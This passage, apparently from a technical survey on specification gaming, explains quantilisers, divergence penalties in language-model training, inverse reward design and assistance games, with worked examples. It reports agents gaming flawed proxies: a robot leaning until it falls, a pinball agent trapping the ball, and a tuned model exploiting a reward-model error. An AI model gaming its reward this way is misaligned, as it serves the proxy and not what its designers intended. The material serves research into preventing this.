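In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out what these guarantees require. He writes true performance as the proxy plus an unknown *implicit reward*, and assumes that the average implicit reward of human demonstrations is at least −k. If the implicit reward is never positive, so that the proxy never underrates an action, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. For a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

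If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. The demonstrations may be fine on average because a few actions with large hidden benefits make up for many with hidden costs. A quantiliser that drops those few actions is left with the costly ones. If the proxy can overrate an action by only a limited amount but can underrate one by any amount, either pure maximisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee.

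Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but its proxy measured how far it leaned forwards. The maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. In another, the proxy was the score in a pinball game, and the maximiser raised it by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers achieved better true performance than the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

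The theory had predicted the opposite, since pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs learned from samples of human play and only approximated true quantilisers. The pinball sample had 380 games, so the top 1 per cent was about four.

The cost bound also weakens quickly if an agent makes many decisions. An agent that uses q = 0.1 for ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The bound is then useless if the harm comes from the whole sequence. The designer can instead apply q once to whole plans, but this requires a base distribution of whole plans. One contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantiliser an open problem.

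### Penalties for leaving familiar options

Most language-model training uses a softer limit. It maximises the expected score minus a penalty proportional to the divergence K from the original model. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · score(y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The reasoning is that a reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, so the farther the answers move from these, the less its scores mean.

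This protects well against moderate errors but poorly against very large ones. Suppose the original model writes a certain terrible answer one time in a million, the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 20, and every other answer scores 0. With β = 1, the terrible answer has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485, and all the others together have a weight of about 1, so the new model writes the terrible answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

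A fixed limit on K is safer, but with K at most 3, the probability of the terrible answer can still rise from one in a million to about a quarter. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 also has a divergence of about 3, but it can't raise that probability above 20 in a million. This is because a quantiliser limits the increase in every answer's probability, while K only measures how far the answers have moved on average.

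Aouad and colleagues also tested this exponential rule and found that the gold score grew with the amount of data much as it did with best-of-N sampling. But they applied the rule to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and a failure too rare to appear in that sample could still matter for a model that answers millions of questions.

Quantilisers and penalties both rely on the original behaviour being safe. If people already do something harmful that the proxy rewards, staying close to what they do doesn't prevent it.

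### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also use the proxy as a clue to what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through.

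A robot that uses *inverse reward design* asks which true objectives could have led Alice to write this reward. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w is a possible true objective and w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · expected true value, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

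where β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each w. There was no lava in training, so an objective that penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns that it doesn't know how she feels about lava.

The robot's best action depends on its prior beliefs and its attitude to risk. Suppose that driving through lava saves 5 steps. If lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a penalty of 100, crossing has an expected value of 5 − 50 = −45, and the robot should go round. But if lava is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, the expected value is 5, and a robot that maximises expected utility will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities. In simulated grid worlds, robots that planned this way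 did substantially better than those that took the reward literally. They could avoid lava even when the designer had never built a lava detector, because the raw sensor readings from lava looked unlike anything in training.

The same reasoning applies to some cases where a proxy stops working. If two sensors always agreed about the target during training, the robot can't tell which one Alice meant. When the sensors later disagree, it heads for a target that both recognise.

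The method assumes that the written reward worked well in training. If Alice's test area had included a flower bed, and she hadn't noticed the robot driving over it, the robot would take her reward as evidence that she doesn't mind. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, the robot must also know the training environment and the set of rewards from which the designer chose. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written, which takes so much computation that in practice the robot has to approximate it.

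### Assistance games

An *assistance game* extends this idea from one written reward to everything a person says and does. The person and the machine share a utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible utility function, updates these probabilities as it observes the person, and acts to maximise expected utility. It may ask a question or wait to see what the person does, because what it learns could change its choice.

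The route planner from the first section can choose a 40-minute toll road through Northgate or a 50-minute free road through Millbridge. Suppose 30 per cent of drivers dislike the toll as much as 20 extra minutes, the rest don't mind it, and asking the driver takes a minute.

| Policy | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Take the toll road | 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 46 |
| Take the free road | 50 |
| Ask, then take the better road | 1 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 44 |

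The planner should ask, but the benefit of asking depends on how reliable it assumes the answers are. If it assumes that drivers answer wrongly 40 per cent of the time, then after a driver says he minds the toll, it assigns a probability of only 0.39 that he does. The toll road then comes to an expected 47.8 minutes, which is still less than 50, so the planner would take it whatever he answered. Whether the planner defers to people when it should therefore depends on how accurately it models their mistakes.

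The true utility function must also be among the possibilities the designer included. If the designer never thought of tolls, the planner gives every utility function that counts them a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. It would have no reason to ask about the toll, and if the driver complained, it would have to attribute the complaint to a mistake or to something else the designer had included.
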